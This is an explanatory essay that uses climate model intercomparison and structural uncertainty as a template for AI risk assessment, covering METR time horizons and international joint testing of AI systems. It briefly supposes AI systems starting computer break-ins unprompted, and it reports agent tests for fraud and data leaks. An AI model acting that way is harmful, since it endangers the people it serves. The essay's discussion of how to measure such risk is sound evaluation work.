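# Climate model intercomparison and structural uncertainty as a template for projecting untested AI systems

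## What problem do climate projection and AI risk assessment share?

Climate projection means calculating how the Earth's climate would change if people emitted greenhouse gases along a stated path. AI risk assessment means estimating how likely AI systems are to cause harm, and how much. People in both fields have to describe conditions that nobody has yet observed, and governments and companies have to act on those descriptions before observation can confirm or correct them. Climate scientists have worked on this problem for decades. They compare models built by separate groups, adjust them against the historical record, use present measurements to rule out some futures, and tie words such as "likely" to stated ranges of probability. AI risk assessment is much younger and has few settled methods, which raises the question of how much it could borrow from climate science.

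### Why nobody can score a projection for 2100

Forecasters can check a one-day weather forecast the next day. A centre that issues daily forecasts compares several hundred predictions a year with their outcomes, in every season, and its staff can use the errors to improve the next version. If the centre gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred occasions, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70 of them.

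A projection for 2100 can't be tested against repeated outcomes, because the Earth will pass through this century only once, and the result will come long after the decisions that depend on it. The distant past provides some evidence, since the Earth has been both colder and warmer than it is now. But as Cael (2022) notes in *Climate nonlinearities*, researchers keep revising their estimates even for the coldest part of the last ice age, the most recent of the ancient periods they use for this purpose.

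*Is it possible to have confidence in climate information* (De Melo Viríssimo, 2026) describes the output of climate models as conditional projections, or statements about what would follow if emissions took a particular course. If emissions take another course, temperatures measured in 2100 will not settle whether the model was right, because any error could come from either the assumed emissions or the model's physics.

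### What a climate model is

A climate model is a computer program that applies the laws of physics to the flow of energy and mass through the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Ault (2025), in *Through the Eyes of the Experts*, notes that the equations resemble those in weather-forecasting models, extended to the whole globe and down to the ocean floor. The program divides air and water into a three-dimensional grid of cells. Each cell of air has a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The program uses equations for fluid motion and the conservation of energy and mass to calculate what passes between neighbouring cells over a short step of simulated time, then updates every cell. It repeats this until it has simulated a century or more. Physicists have tested these equations in many other settings, and the equations hold in both warm and cold climates.

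The model's cells are too large to represent individual clouds. Ault gives the example of a cell 50 by 50 kilometres, while a cloud may be one kilometre across. The model cannot leave clouds out, because they reflect sunlight and trap heat. Modellers therefore use a parameterization, a simplified formula that stands in for a process too small or too complex to calculate directly. A very simple one for clouds takes the average humidity of a cell and assigns some cloud cover once the humidity passes a threshold, say 80%. Convection (the rising of warm, moist air in columns much narrower than a cell), turbulence near the ground and small ocean eddies also need such formulas. These formulas are based partly on physics and partly on measurements from the present climate, so they may work less well on a warmer planet.

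Climate models share equations and formulas with weather models, which gives some reassurance. Daily forecasts test how these handle the movement of air and moisture over a few days. They provide much less evidence about processes that matter only over decades, such as how cloud cover responds when the whole planet has warmed.

### Three sources of uncertainty, and a division within one of them

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, sorted the disagreement among temperature projections from 15 global models under three emissions scenarios into three sources. Scenario uncertainty exists because nobody knows how much people will emit. Internal variability is the climate's fluctuation without any outside influence. Model uncertainty exists because models respond differently to the same emissions.

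Internal variability is the least intuitive of these. In Ault's analogy, a skilled folder makes many identical paper aeroplanes and throws them from the same spot with the same force, but they land in different places. Climate scientists do the equivalent by running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. *Uncertainty*, a primer from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), gives an example for northern South America in which two runs of the same model, under the same emissions, differ by 1°C in their average temperature for 2081–2100.

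The relative size of these sources of uncertainty depends on how far ahead the projection runs. For the first decade, Hawkins and Sutton attributed 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions to internal variability. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty dominated over almost the whole globe and accounted for more than 70% of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth, the choice of emissions scenario mattered most over much of the globe, but model uncertainty was still larger at high latitudes. These shares are rough because they come from only three scenarios and whichever models research groups had submitted. Hawkins and Sutton expected better data to change the numbers but not the pattern.

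De Melo Viríssimo goes further and attributes most of the uncertainty in climate projections to model uncertainty. That seems too general for global temperature late in the century, where NCAR attributes the largest share to emissions. It fits the middle decades better. It also fits regional rainfall better, because differences between emissions scenarios there are often much smaller than differences between models.

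Model uncertainty is also the part that research might reduce, together with some of the uncertainty from internal variability in the first decade or so. Hawkins and Sutton were hopeful about this in 2009. But Flavio Lehner, a climate scientist at Cornell University whom Ault interviewed, says the spread of regional projections is about the same after several generations of models.

Model uncertainty has two parts. Parametric uncertainty concerns the values of the numbers inside a model whose structure is taken as given. In the cloud formula above, for example, the threshold might be 80% or 85%. Structural uncertainty concerns which equations or causal structure the model should have. Cloud cover might depend on rising air as well as humidity, in which case no choice of threshold would make the formula correct.

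Researchers can explore parametric uncertainty systematically by running one model repeatedly with different parameter values and looking at how far the results spread. They have no comparable procedure for structural uncertainty, because nobody has a list of all the equations the model might have used. Instead, they usually compare models from different research groups, but NCAR warns that these models may not cover the full range and may not be independent of one another.

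### The simplest case, worked through

A single equation is enough to show both kinds of uncertainty at work. Climate scientists use the word forcing for a change imposed on the climate's energy balance from outside, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). A doubling of carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.9 W/m²: the planet takes in that much more energy than it sends back to space. It warms as a result, and as it warms it sheds more heat. The feedback strength is the extra heat that it sheds for each degree of warming, and a reasonable round value is 1.3 W/m² per degree. In symbols,

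c × (rate of warming) = F − λT

where F is the forcing, T the warming so far, λ the feedback strength, and c the heat capacity, which determines how fast the surface responds. Warming stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, and at that point T = F/λ. With the values above, 3.9 divided by 1.3 gives 3 degrees. This figure, the long-run global warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, is the equilibrium climate sensitivity, or climate sensitivity for short.

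The answer depends heavily on the divisor:

| Feedback strength (W/m² per degree) | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.2 degrees |
| 1.6 | 2.4 degrees |
| 1.3 | 3.0 degrees |
| 1.0 | 3.9 degrees |
| 0.8 | 4.9 degrees |

Overestimating the feedback causes a larger error in projected warming than underestimating it by the same amount. If the estimate is 1.3 and the true value is 0.5 higher, the planet warms 0.8 degrees less than expected. If the true value is 0.5 lower, the planet warms 1.9 degrees more. So high sensitivities are hard to rule out, even for researchers who know the feedback fairly well. Hawkins and Sutton remarked that the uncertainty in climate sensitivity had shrunk little since 1990, and current models still give very different values.

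Clouds are the main reason the divisor is uncertain. A warmer surface radiates more heat, which alone would put the feedback strength a little above 3. Other changes lower it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Physicists understand these effects reasonably well. Clouds are harder to understand because low, thick clouds mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, high, thin ones mostly warm it, and warming may change the amount and height of both. An error of a few tenths of a watt in the cloud term is enough to move the answer from one row of the table to the next, and models have to parameterize clouds.

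All of this takes the equation as given and varies a number in it. Cael also considered uncertainty about the equation itself, comparing six versions: the plain one above (with heat loss to the deep ocean folded into λ) and five with an added term, such as a feedback that changes as the planet warms. Cael treated all six as equally plausible at the start, then weighted them by how well they reproduced global temperatures from 1850 to 2020. The version with a temperature-dependent feedback did best but received only 45% of the probability, so 170 years of temperature data were not enough to determine which equation to use. Under an emissions path similar to current reduction targets, the middle half of the projections for 2100 covered a range about three times as wide across all six versions as for the best version alone.

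The winning equation's feedback also grew stronger with warming, which makes each further degree harder to reach, whereas large climate models usually show the reverse. Cael suggests the difference is probably because recent warming has been concentrated in tropical regions that shed heat efficiently, a pattern that is unlikely to last. The equation that best fits the past may therefore underestimate future warming. The exact ratio is only a rough guide, because it comes from a very simple model and one particular list of alternatives. Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for the largest models, because they take too much computing power to run often enough.

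### The AI version of the problem

The nearest equivalent to a climate model in AI risk assessment is a risk model, an explicit structure such as an event tree that links what an AI system can do to the probability and size of harm. It is separate from the AI system itself, which developers often also call a "model". A simple risk model for computer break-ins might multiply the number of people who would attempt one with an AI system's help by the share who would succeed and by the average damage. Uncertainty about the success rate is parametric. Leaving out break-ins that an AI system starts without anyone's instruction would be a structural error, and collecting better data on human attackers would not expose it.

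The evidence for such a model comes from existing AI systems, which are weaker than the ones that cause most concern. They often work under restrictions on what they may access or do, and much of what people know about them comes from staged tests. The decision, however, concerns stronger systems in open use. An untested regime is a range of AI capability, autonomy or deployment in which no one has yet observed a system. It is the counterpart of the climate of 2100 in climate projection, except that a developer can enter it on the day of a release.

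Even existing AI systems can exceed the range that current tests measure reliably. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it by having people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to the time people needed. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

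The difficulty had been visible for some months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated, rather than measured, how long they took humans. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic system, the central estimate of the time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also warned in March that results were becoming more sensitive to the analyst's choices, citing a statistical correction that had lowered recent systems' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

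According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update of 20 November, six months after the notice, includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some that are more open-ended. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the tasks METR was using in May. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

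Making test tasks longer does not make them representative of ordinary work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained and a program can usually score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, as of October, AI agents completed 46% of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates are far below what a 12-hour or 16-hour horizon would suggest, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the figures involve different AI systems and a different way of judging success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam takes such data as proof that forecasts based on test scores badly overstate what AI systems can do at work.

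Cotra had erred in the other direction. In January 2026, her middle estimate was that the longest measured horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The two complaints are compatible, because scores on a fixed set of tasks can rise faster than a forecaster expects and still be a poor guide to what the same AI systems accomplish in an office.

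## How does a climate model intercomparison work, and what does agreement show?

Researchers study structural uncertainty mainly by comparing models from different groups, but the comparison is informative only if the groups run the same experiment. If one group assumes heavy air pollution over Asia and another assumes clean air, their projections will differ even if their models are identical. In a model intercomparison, independent groups therefore run the same specified experiments and publish the results in a common format.

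### From AMIP to CMIP7

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began around 1989, established the method. In *AMIP*, Gates (1992) described the same task for every group, which was to simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 1988 using the sea-surface temperatures and sea ice observed each month. Because every model received a realistic ocean surface, large errors in its winds or rainfall pointed to its treatment of the atmosphere or the land. Researchers still use this design, and have recently applied it to machine-learned atmosphere models too. It can't produce a projection by itself because it requires observed sea-surface temperatures, which don't exist for future years.

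In 1995 the World Climate Research Programme started the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) for models in which ocean and atmosphere affect each other. The first phase collected runs with no change in forcing, and the second added runs with a steady rise in carbon dioxide. The third phase opened its results to researchers everywhere, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, drew on them for its 2007 report. The organisers then skipped the number four, so the current phase, CMIP7, is the sixth, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate notes in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026).

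CMIP7 is now under way. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, expect more than 30 modelling centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data.

### What each compulsory experiment isolates

To take part, a centre must run a compulsory set of experiments. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this set the project's "entry card".

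The control run shows how a model behaves when the outside influences on its climate, called forcings, stay constant. Greenhouse gases, air pollution and land use stay at their 1850 values for centuries of simulated time. Sunlight stays at its average over two solar cycles, and volcanic haze at its average from 1850 to 2021. Without any volcanic haze, the model's ocean would settle into a slightly warmer state, and the first eruptions in a later experiment would then cause an artificial drift. Because the forcings are constant, any fluctuation is internal variability, but a steady trend is a fault, usually because the deep ocean takes millennia to settle and the centre could not run the model that long. Dunne and colleagues recommend at least 100 years of control run before other experiments branch off from it, so that analysts can measure the drift and allow for it.

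The historical run starts from the control run and adds the forcings of 1850 to 2021, including greenhouse gases, pollution, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Researchers can compare it directly with more than a century of measurements. However, the comparison tests the combined effect of these forcings, so a model that warms too much in response to carbon dioxide can still match the record if it also cools too much in response to pollution.

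In the 1% run, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year while all other inputs stay at their 1850 levels. The concentration doubles after 70 years, since 1.01 multiplied by itself 70 times is about 2. Each doubling adds roughly the same forcing, about 3.9 W/m², so the forcing rises almost linearly, by 0.056 W/m² a year. Scientists call the warming around year 70 the transient climate response. It is smaller than the climate sensitivity because the ocean is still taking up heat. Two models with the same climate sensitivity can have different transient responses if one carries heat into the deep ocean faster.

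The abrupt run quadruples carbon dioxide on the first day and holds it there. The jump is unrealistic, but it is large enough for the response to stand out from internal variability. The forcing stays constant, so all later change comes from the model's response. Gregory and colleagues (2004), in *A new method for diagnosing radiative forcing and climate sensitivity*, showed how to get both the forcing and the feedback strength from such a run. The planet's energy imbalance at any moment is F − λT, the right-hand side of the simple energy equation. A plot of imbalance against warming should therefore be a straight line that starts at the forcing F and falls by the feedback strength λ for each degree.

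Suppose the imbalance is 3.9 W/m² when the model has warmed by 3 degrees, and 1.95 W/m² when it has warmed by 4.5. The line falls by 1.95 over 1.5 degrees, so λ is 1.3. Extending the line back to zero warming gives a forcing of 7.8 W/m², which is the forcing from two doublings of CO₂. Extending it forward to zero imbalance gives a final warming of 6 degrees. Half of this, 3 degrees, is the model's climate sensitivity. In practice the points often follow a curve, because the feedback changes as the pattern of warming changes, and a line through the first 150 years tends to underestimate the sensitivity. Dunne and colleagues now recommend that centres run the experiment for 300 years.

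CMIP7 also requires an AMIP run and three atmosphere-only runs in which the sea surface stays at its pre-industrial temperature. Because the sea can't warm, most feedbacks can't operate, and the remaining imbalance is close to the forcing alone. Two models may calculate different forcings from the same amount of carbon dioxide, so analysts use these runs to tell whether a difference in warming comes from the forcing or from the feedback.

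### Common inputs, a common format and an open archive

Centres need the same inputs to run the same experiment. The CMIP Forcings Task Team (2025) announced the complete set of historical inputs on 14 October 2025, in 12 categories, including greenhouse gases, volcanic emissions, sunlight, land use and ozone.

A drawback of common inputs is that an error in them reaches many models at once. CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), a log of notices from the project's coordinating office, includes a February case in which ozone levels jumped between the control data and the start of the historical data. The providers issued a corrected file with about 10% more ozone over the historical period, and the heads of CMIP recommended that centres relying on the original file repeat their runs if possible. Comparing those centres' models with one another could not have shown how much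 the error mattered, because all of them had received it.

Shared inputs can also hide uncertainty. In most earlier experiments, centres gave their models the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Many recent models can instead start from emissions and calculate how much the land and ocean absorb. When centres ran CMIP6 models this way, the simulated concentration for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high, as Dunne and colleagues report. Models that receive the correct concentration as an input can't make this error, so they appear to agree more closely than they would if each calculated it. CMIP7 encourages centres to run their models from emissions wherever they can.

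Before a centre publishes results, it must register a standard description of its model and convert the output into files with agreed variable names and units. Software then checks the files. The Earth System Grid Federation, a network of linked data centres, stores them and gives researchers access. CMIP asks users to cite the exact version of each dataset. Because the files share a format, a researcher can write one program to analyse the output of every model in the archive, without running any of the models.

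The arrangement's incentives are misaligned because modelling centres bear most of the cost, while much of the scientific credit goes to the people who analyse the data. Dunne and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that no centre or government yet has the means to run the system as a permanent service.

### The Assessment Fast Track, and what CMIP7 has delivered

CMIP6 endorsed 22 specialised intercomparisons, on topics from clouds to ice sheets. Each one's requests were reasonable, but together they overloaded the modelling centres, which were also trying to finish in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment. For CMIP7, the organisers let about 40 such projects set their own timetables, and picked out a small optional group of experiments, called the Assessment Fast Track, that the next IPCC assessment is most likely to need. According to CMIP, a task team proposed a first list in September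 2023, consulted the centres and the wider community twice, and won endorsement for a final list after a meeting in March 2024.

The Fast Track includes seven new emissions scenarios, described in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) designed them to cover high, medium and low levels of climate change, with the medium level based on current policy. Dingley and colleagues report that CMIP has asked centres to begin with the highest scenario and the "very low" one. The top of the range is lower than in CMIP6, because cheap renewable energy and climate policy have made the old high scenario implausible.

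New scenarios make the model generations harder to compare. If CMIP7 projections for 2100 are cooler than those of CMIP6, the cause could be a change in the models or in the assumed emissions. The 1% and abrupt runs avoid this problem because their design has hardly changed, so scientists rely on them to judge whether models have converged.

CMIP6 was still the most recent full generation in late 2026 because CMIP7 results have arrived slowly. The archive was due to accept CMIP7 data on 11 May 2026, then on 1 June, and CMIP IPO announced on 4 June that it was ready. In August, *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) described a tool for comparing new runs with observations soon after the runs arrive. EERIE, a European ocean-modelling project, held a seminar on 16 November, announced in *All things CMIP7* (2026), about results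 from data in the archive or "on the way", including some from a Met Office model. CLIVAR, an international programme on the ocean and climate variability, plans a workshop in January 2027 to analyse the runs available by then. Its organisers hope for papers by 15 March 2027, which they give as the deadline for the IPCC's seventh assessment.

### A spread that has not narrowed

In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Zelinka and colleagues (2020) calculated climate sensitivity for 27 CMIP6 models from their abrupt runs. The values ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees, and ten models exceeded 4.5. If every model had a forcing of 3.9 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide, the lowest and highest values would correspond to feedback strengths of about 2.2 and 0.7 W/m² per degree. Zelinka and colleagues traced the higher values mainly to clouds outside the tropics, where warming reduced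 low cloud more in many of the new models than in the previous generation.

Earlier generations had covered a narrower range, as Meehl and colleagues (2020) show in *Context for interpreting equilibrium climate sensitivity and transient climate response from the CMIP6 Earth system models*.

| Generation | Lowest sensitivity | Highest sensitivity | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2.1 degrees | 4.4 degrees | 2.3 degrees |
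| CMIP5 | 2.1 degrees | 4.7 degrees | 2.6 degrees |
| CMIP6 | 1.8 degrees | 5.6 degrees | 3.8 degrees |

The comparison needs some caution because a range depends on its two most extreme members. One unusual model can widen it, and a larger collection is more likely to contain one. Zelinka and colleagues did not find the rise in average sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6 statistically significant. Still, the models' sensitivities show no sign of converging, even though their grids became much finer and their simulations of the present climate improved.

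One reason is that a more realistic treatment of one process can expose errors in another. Dunne and colleagues give the example of soil carbon. Only one CMIP6 model represented soil microbes explicitly, and it was among the worst at reproducing the amount of carbon in soils. Adding a process also adds parameters and often a new choice of equations. The simpler models may have agreed more closely because they all left out the same processes.

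It is also risky to treat an ensemble's range as a limit on what could happen. In 2015, someone who assumed that only values within the CMIP5 range were credible would have excluded anything above 4.7 degrees. Within a few years, several experienced groups had built models with higher values. Other evidence later led experts to judge some of these models too sensitive, but the CMIP5 ensemble could not have justified ruling them out in advance.

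### How many independent models are there?

CMIP has no sampling design, so statisticians can't draw conclusions from it as they would from a random sample of voters. It is an ensemble of opportunity, made up of whatever models groups happened to submit. One centre may submit four versions of its model and another only one. Each group also tries to build the best model it can, and few have reason to explore the most extreme settings the evidence allows. When one centre deliberately varies the parameters of a single model, the resulting ensemble does follow a design, but the model's structure stays the same.

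The groups also borrow code from one another. Australia's ACCESS models have used the atmosphere component of the UK Met Office's model, and Norway's NorESM builds on a model from NCAR. Borrowing makes sense for a small team because an atmosphere component takes many years to write and test.

Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, looked for the effects of shared ancestry in the models' output. They measured how much each pair of models differed in simulated maps of temperature and rainfall, then grouped the most similar ones into a family tree. Models from the same institution, or from different institutions that shared code, tended to sit on the same branch. Most CMIP5 models also closely resembled their own predecessors, so the new generation was not an independent check on the previous one.

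Abramowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that modeling groups share more than code. The groups read the same papers, use the same ideas for parameterizations, and evaluate their models against the same observations, so two programs with no code in common may have similar errors. For the same reason, counting institutions doesn't give the number of independent models. The degree of dependence also varies with the question, since two models might share an ocean component but treat clouds differently.

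A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that N models have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N, so with 30 models it is a thirtieth of σ². If ρ is 0.5, the factor [1 + (N − 1)ρ] is 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, and the variance is 15.5/30 of σ², slightly more than half. Two independent models would give about the same variance. In general, the effective number of independent models is N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

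| Correlation between errors | Effective number from 30 models | Effective number from 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Each model's error can be split into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging cancels the models' own errors but leaves the shared part. If the correlation between models' errors is 0.5, the shared part accounts for half the variance, so averaging even a thousand models could not reduce the error variance below half that of a single model.

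The shared part of the error also doesn't show up in the ensemble's spread, because it shifts every model equally. Suppose the typical error is 1 degree and the correlation between models' errors is 0.5. The standard deviation across the 30 models will be only about 0.7 degrees. An analyst who assumes independence will divide this by the square root of 30 and report an uncertainty of 0.13 degrees in the average. The true uncertainty is 0.72 degrees, more than five times as large.

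### Two readings of an ensemble

The calculation assumes that the correlation between the models' errors is known. Nobody can measure it for a projection, because measuring the errors requires knowing the actual outcome. Statisticians have instead proposed two general assumptions about how the models relate to the real climate.

The "truth plus error" assumption treats each model as the real climate plus an independent error with a mean of zero, so the average approaches the truth as more models are added. If individual models are typically off by 1 degree, the average of 30 models would typically be off by about 0.18 degrees, and the average of 120 by about 0.09. Few climate scientists would defend that conclusion, since it implies that adding models could eliminate uncertainty even if no one learned more about clouds.

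The alternative is to treat the real climate as exchangeable with the models, as if it were one more draw from the distribution that produced them. If the models have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the true value will typically lie about 1 degree from their average, however many models there are. Adding models only improves the estimate of the distribution's centre and width.

The two assumptions imply different patterns in past observations, so researchers can test them. Suppose researchers rank the measured value of some quantity among the values from 19 models, at many places on the globe. The measurement should fall into each of the 20 possible positions about equally often if the real climate is exchangeable with the models, but nearly always near the middle if the models scatter evenly around the truth. Annan and Hargreaves (2010) ran such tests in *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble*.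 The results were broadly consistent with exchangeability and clearly incompatible with truth plus error, although the models spread slightly too widely and had some modest biases.

Exchangeability also explains why 0.5 is a sensible correlation for the worked example. Every model's error is measured against the same truth, so if the truth lies on the cold side of the distribution, nearly every model will look too warm. The errors are therefore correlated even if each group worked alone. When the truth varies as much as the models do, this effect alone produces a correlation of exactly 0.5, and shared code would raise it.

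A good result for CMIP3 does not guarantee good results for other quantities or later generations of models. Dunne and colleagues describe a case in which CMIP6 did badly. Over recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the eastern part has cooled slightly, but the models on average simulate the opposite pattern. The observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the models' range or outside it. Researchers do not know whether the models respond wrongly to greenhouse gases or have too little internal variability. The mismatch matters for global projections because the pattern of sea-surface temperature affects clouds and therefore the overall feedback.

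### Does agreement count as evidence?

Philosophers call a result robust if it holds across many different models, and they disagree about how much evidence robustness provides. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined several arguments for inferring truth from agreement and found that none worked for the climate models of the time. Suppose every model projects a drier climate for some region. The projection is probably correct if at least one of the models is probably right on this question. To justify believing this, a scientist would need either an ensemble built to cover the plausible alternatives or a record of success on similar questions. An ensemble of opportunity is not built that way, and long-range projections have no such record.

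Parker also considered the more modest claim that agreement should at least make people more confident. This depends on how likely the models would be to agree if the projection were false. Suppose a scientist starts with even odds that the region will dry, and the models would agree nine times in ten if it were going to. If they would agree only one time in ten otherwise, their agreement raises the probability of drying to 90%. But if shared assumptions would make them agree six times in ten even when the projection is false, the probability rises only to 60%.

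Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, gives agreement more weight. Her main example is twentieth-century warming. Climate models represent clouds, oceans and pollution in different ways, but all include the effect of greenhouse gases and reproduce the observed warming. Laboratory measurements or field observations also support many of the models' other components. Lloyd argues that the repeated success of such varied models supports the claim that greenhouse gases caused the warming.

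Parker and Lloyd disagree less than they first appear to, because Parker is mostly concerned with specific predictions and Lloyd with a causal explanation. The remaining disagreement is about the components that models share. Lloyd argues that agreement between models confirms a shared component, whereas researchers who study model genealogy see it as a source of common error. Which view applies depends on whether the component has support from outside the models. Physicists can measure carbon dioxide's absorption of heat in a laboratory, but a formula for tropical convection that five centres copied from the same paper may have very little outside support. Agreement that carbon dioxide warms the planet is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement on the summer rainfall of one region.

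Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, describe two ways to design a better ensemble. If a model is a set of interchangeable parts, scientists could systematically swap parts such as cloud formulas and ocean components to learn how much each choice matters. But a model is also the result of many decisions by a team of experts, which makes an ensemble a sample of expert judgement. On that view, organisers should consider who the teams are, how they were trained and how freely they make their choices. The two designs can complement each other, because separate teams may think of new parts, while swapping covers only existing ones.

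In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), Parker also proposes testing whether a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, rather than whether it is true. Every climate model omits some things and simplifies others, so it is false in some respects, and testing its truth is of little use. A model might be adequate for estimating global temperature in 2050 to within half a degree but useless for estimating the heaviest daily rainfall in an Alpine valley, a difference that an overall ranking of models would hide.

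Applying the standard requires deciding which observations bear on the purpose. A good match with the present climate may not be relevant, since a model can reproduce today's average temperature very well and still have the wrong feedback strength. To show that a model is adequate for a projection, researchers need to understand which processes will control the change and test how the model represents them.

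### Weighting models by skill and independence

The simplest way to combine projections is to give each model equal weight, but this favours centres that submit many versions, and it gives poor models as much influence as good ones. *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (Knutti and colleagues, 2017) proposed a formula that deals with both problems. A model's weight is its skill score divided by its crowding score. The skill score falls towards zero as the model's distance from relevant observations grows. The crowding score starts at one, and each other model adds between zero and one to it, with more similar models adding more.

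Suppose three models project warmings of 4, 4 and 2.5 degrees, and the two warmer ones are near-copies. With equal weights, the average is 3.5 degrees. If all three are equally skilful, each copy has a crowding score of 2 and so a weight of one half, while the third model keeps a weight of 1. The average falls to 3.25 degrees. If the copies have half the skill score of the third model, their weights drop to a quarter each and the average falls to 3.0 degrees.

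Brunner and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to CMIP6 in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*. Under the highest emissions scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 degrees and narrowed the likely range by 13%. This was mainly because several of the models that projected the most warming had reproduced past temperature trends poorly.

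These numbers depend on the analyst's choices, such as which observations to use and how quickly the weights should fall with distance. If the weights fall too quickly, one or two models dominate and the result may be worse than a plain average. Abramowitz and colleagues recommend testing any scheme out of sample. Because the future can't be observed yet, researchers pick one model and treat its run as reality. They use its simulated past to weight the others and check the weighted projection against its simulated future, then repeat with each model in turn. The test is too easy if the chosen model has close relatives in the ensemble, so they should leave those out.

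Even a weighting scheme that passes the test can't produce an average outside the range of the models. If every model warms the wrong side of the Pacific, any weighted average will too, and the test won't reveal the error because the models that stand in for reality share it.

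## What would an intercomparison for AI risk compare?

CMIP, the climate intercomparison, compares models of the Earth. An AI counterpart would compare models of AI systems, not the systems themselves. The two are easy to confuse because developers call their AI systems "models", and because many organisations already publish tables comparing AI systems' scores on the same tests. Such a table shows which AI system does better today, but it contains no projections, so it can't show how much a projection depends on its assumptions.

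In an intercomparison for AI risk, either risk models or progress models could take the place of climate models. Progress models project how fast AI capabilities will grow. Estimating risk two years ahead requires both kinds, much as projecting the climate in 2100 requires an emissions path as well as a climate model.

### What the joint testing exercises compare

Governments have so far coordinated on tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI systems, has run three joint exercises. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one AI system, Llama-3.1 405B, on public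 sets of questions.

One set, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the system eight worked examples before each question, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to differences in how long answers could be and how the final answer was extracted from the text. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

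On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The system scored 82.7 out of 100 for the American team, which gave detailed instructions and had it reason step by step. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The scores differed because the teams were measuring slightly different things, not because of a bug. Someone worried about a determined attacker would want the highest score, since an attacker will also work on the instructions.

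*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the second exercise to February 2025. That exercise examined how well AI systems follow safety rules in different languages. In the third, described in the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the network examined agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks.

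Part of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two other AI systems judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked the verdicts. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that one judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people. Two testers could therefore report different levels of safety for the same behaviour only because they used different judges.

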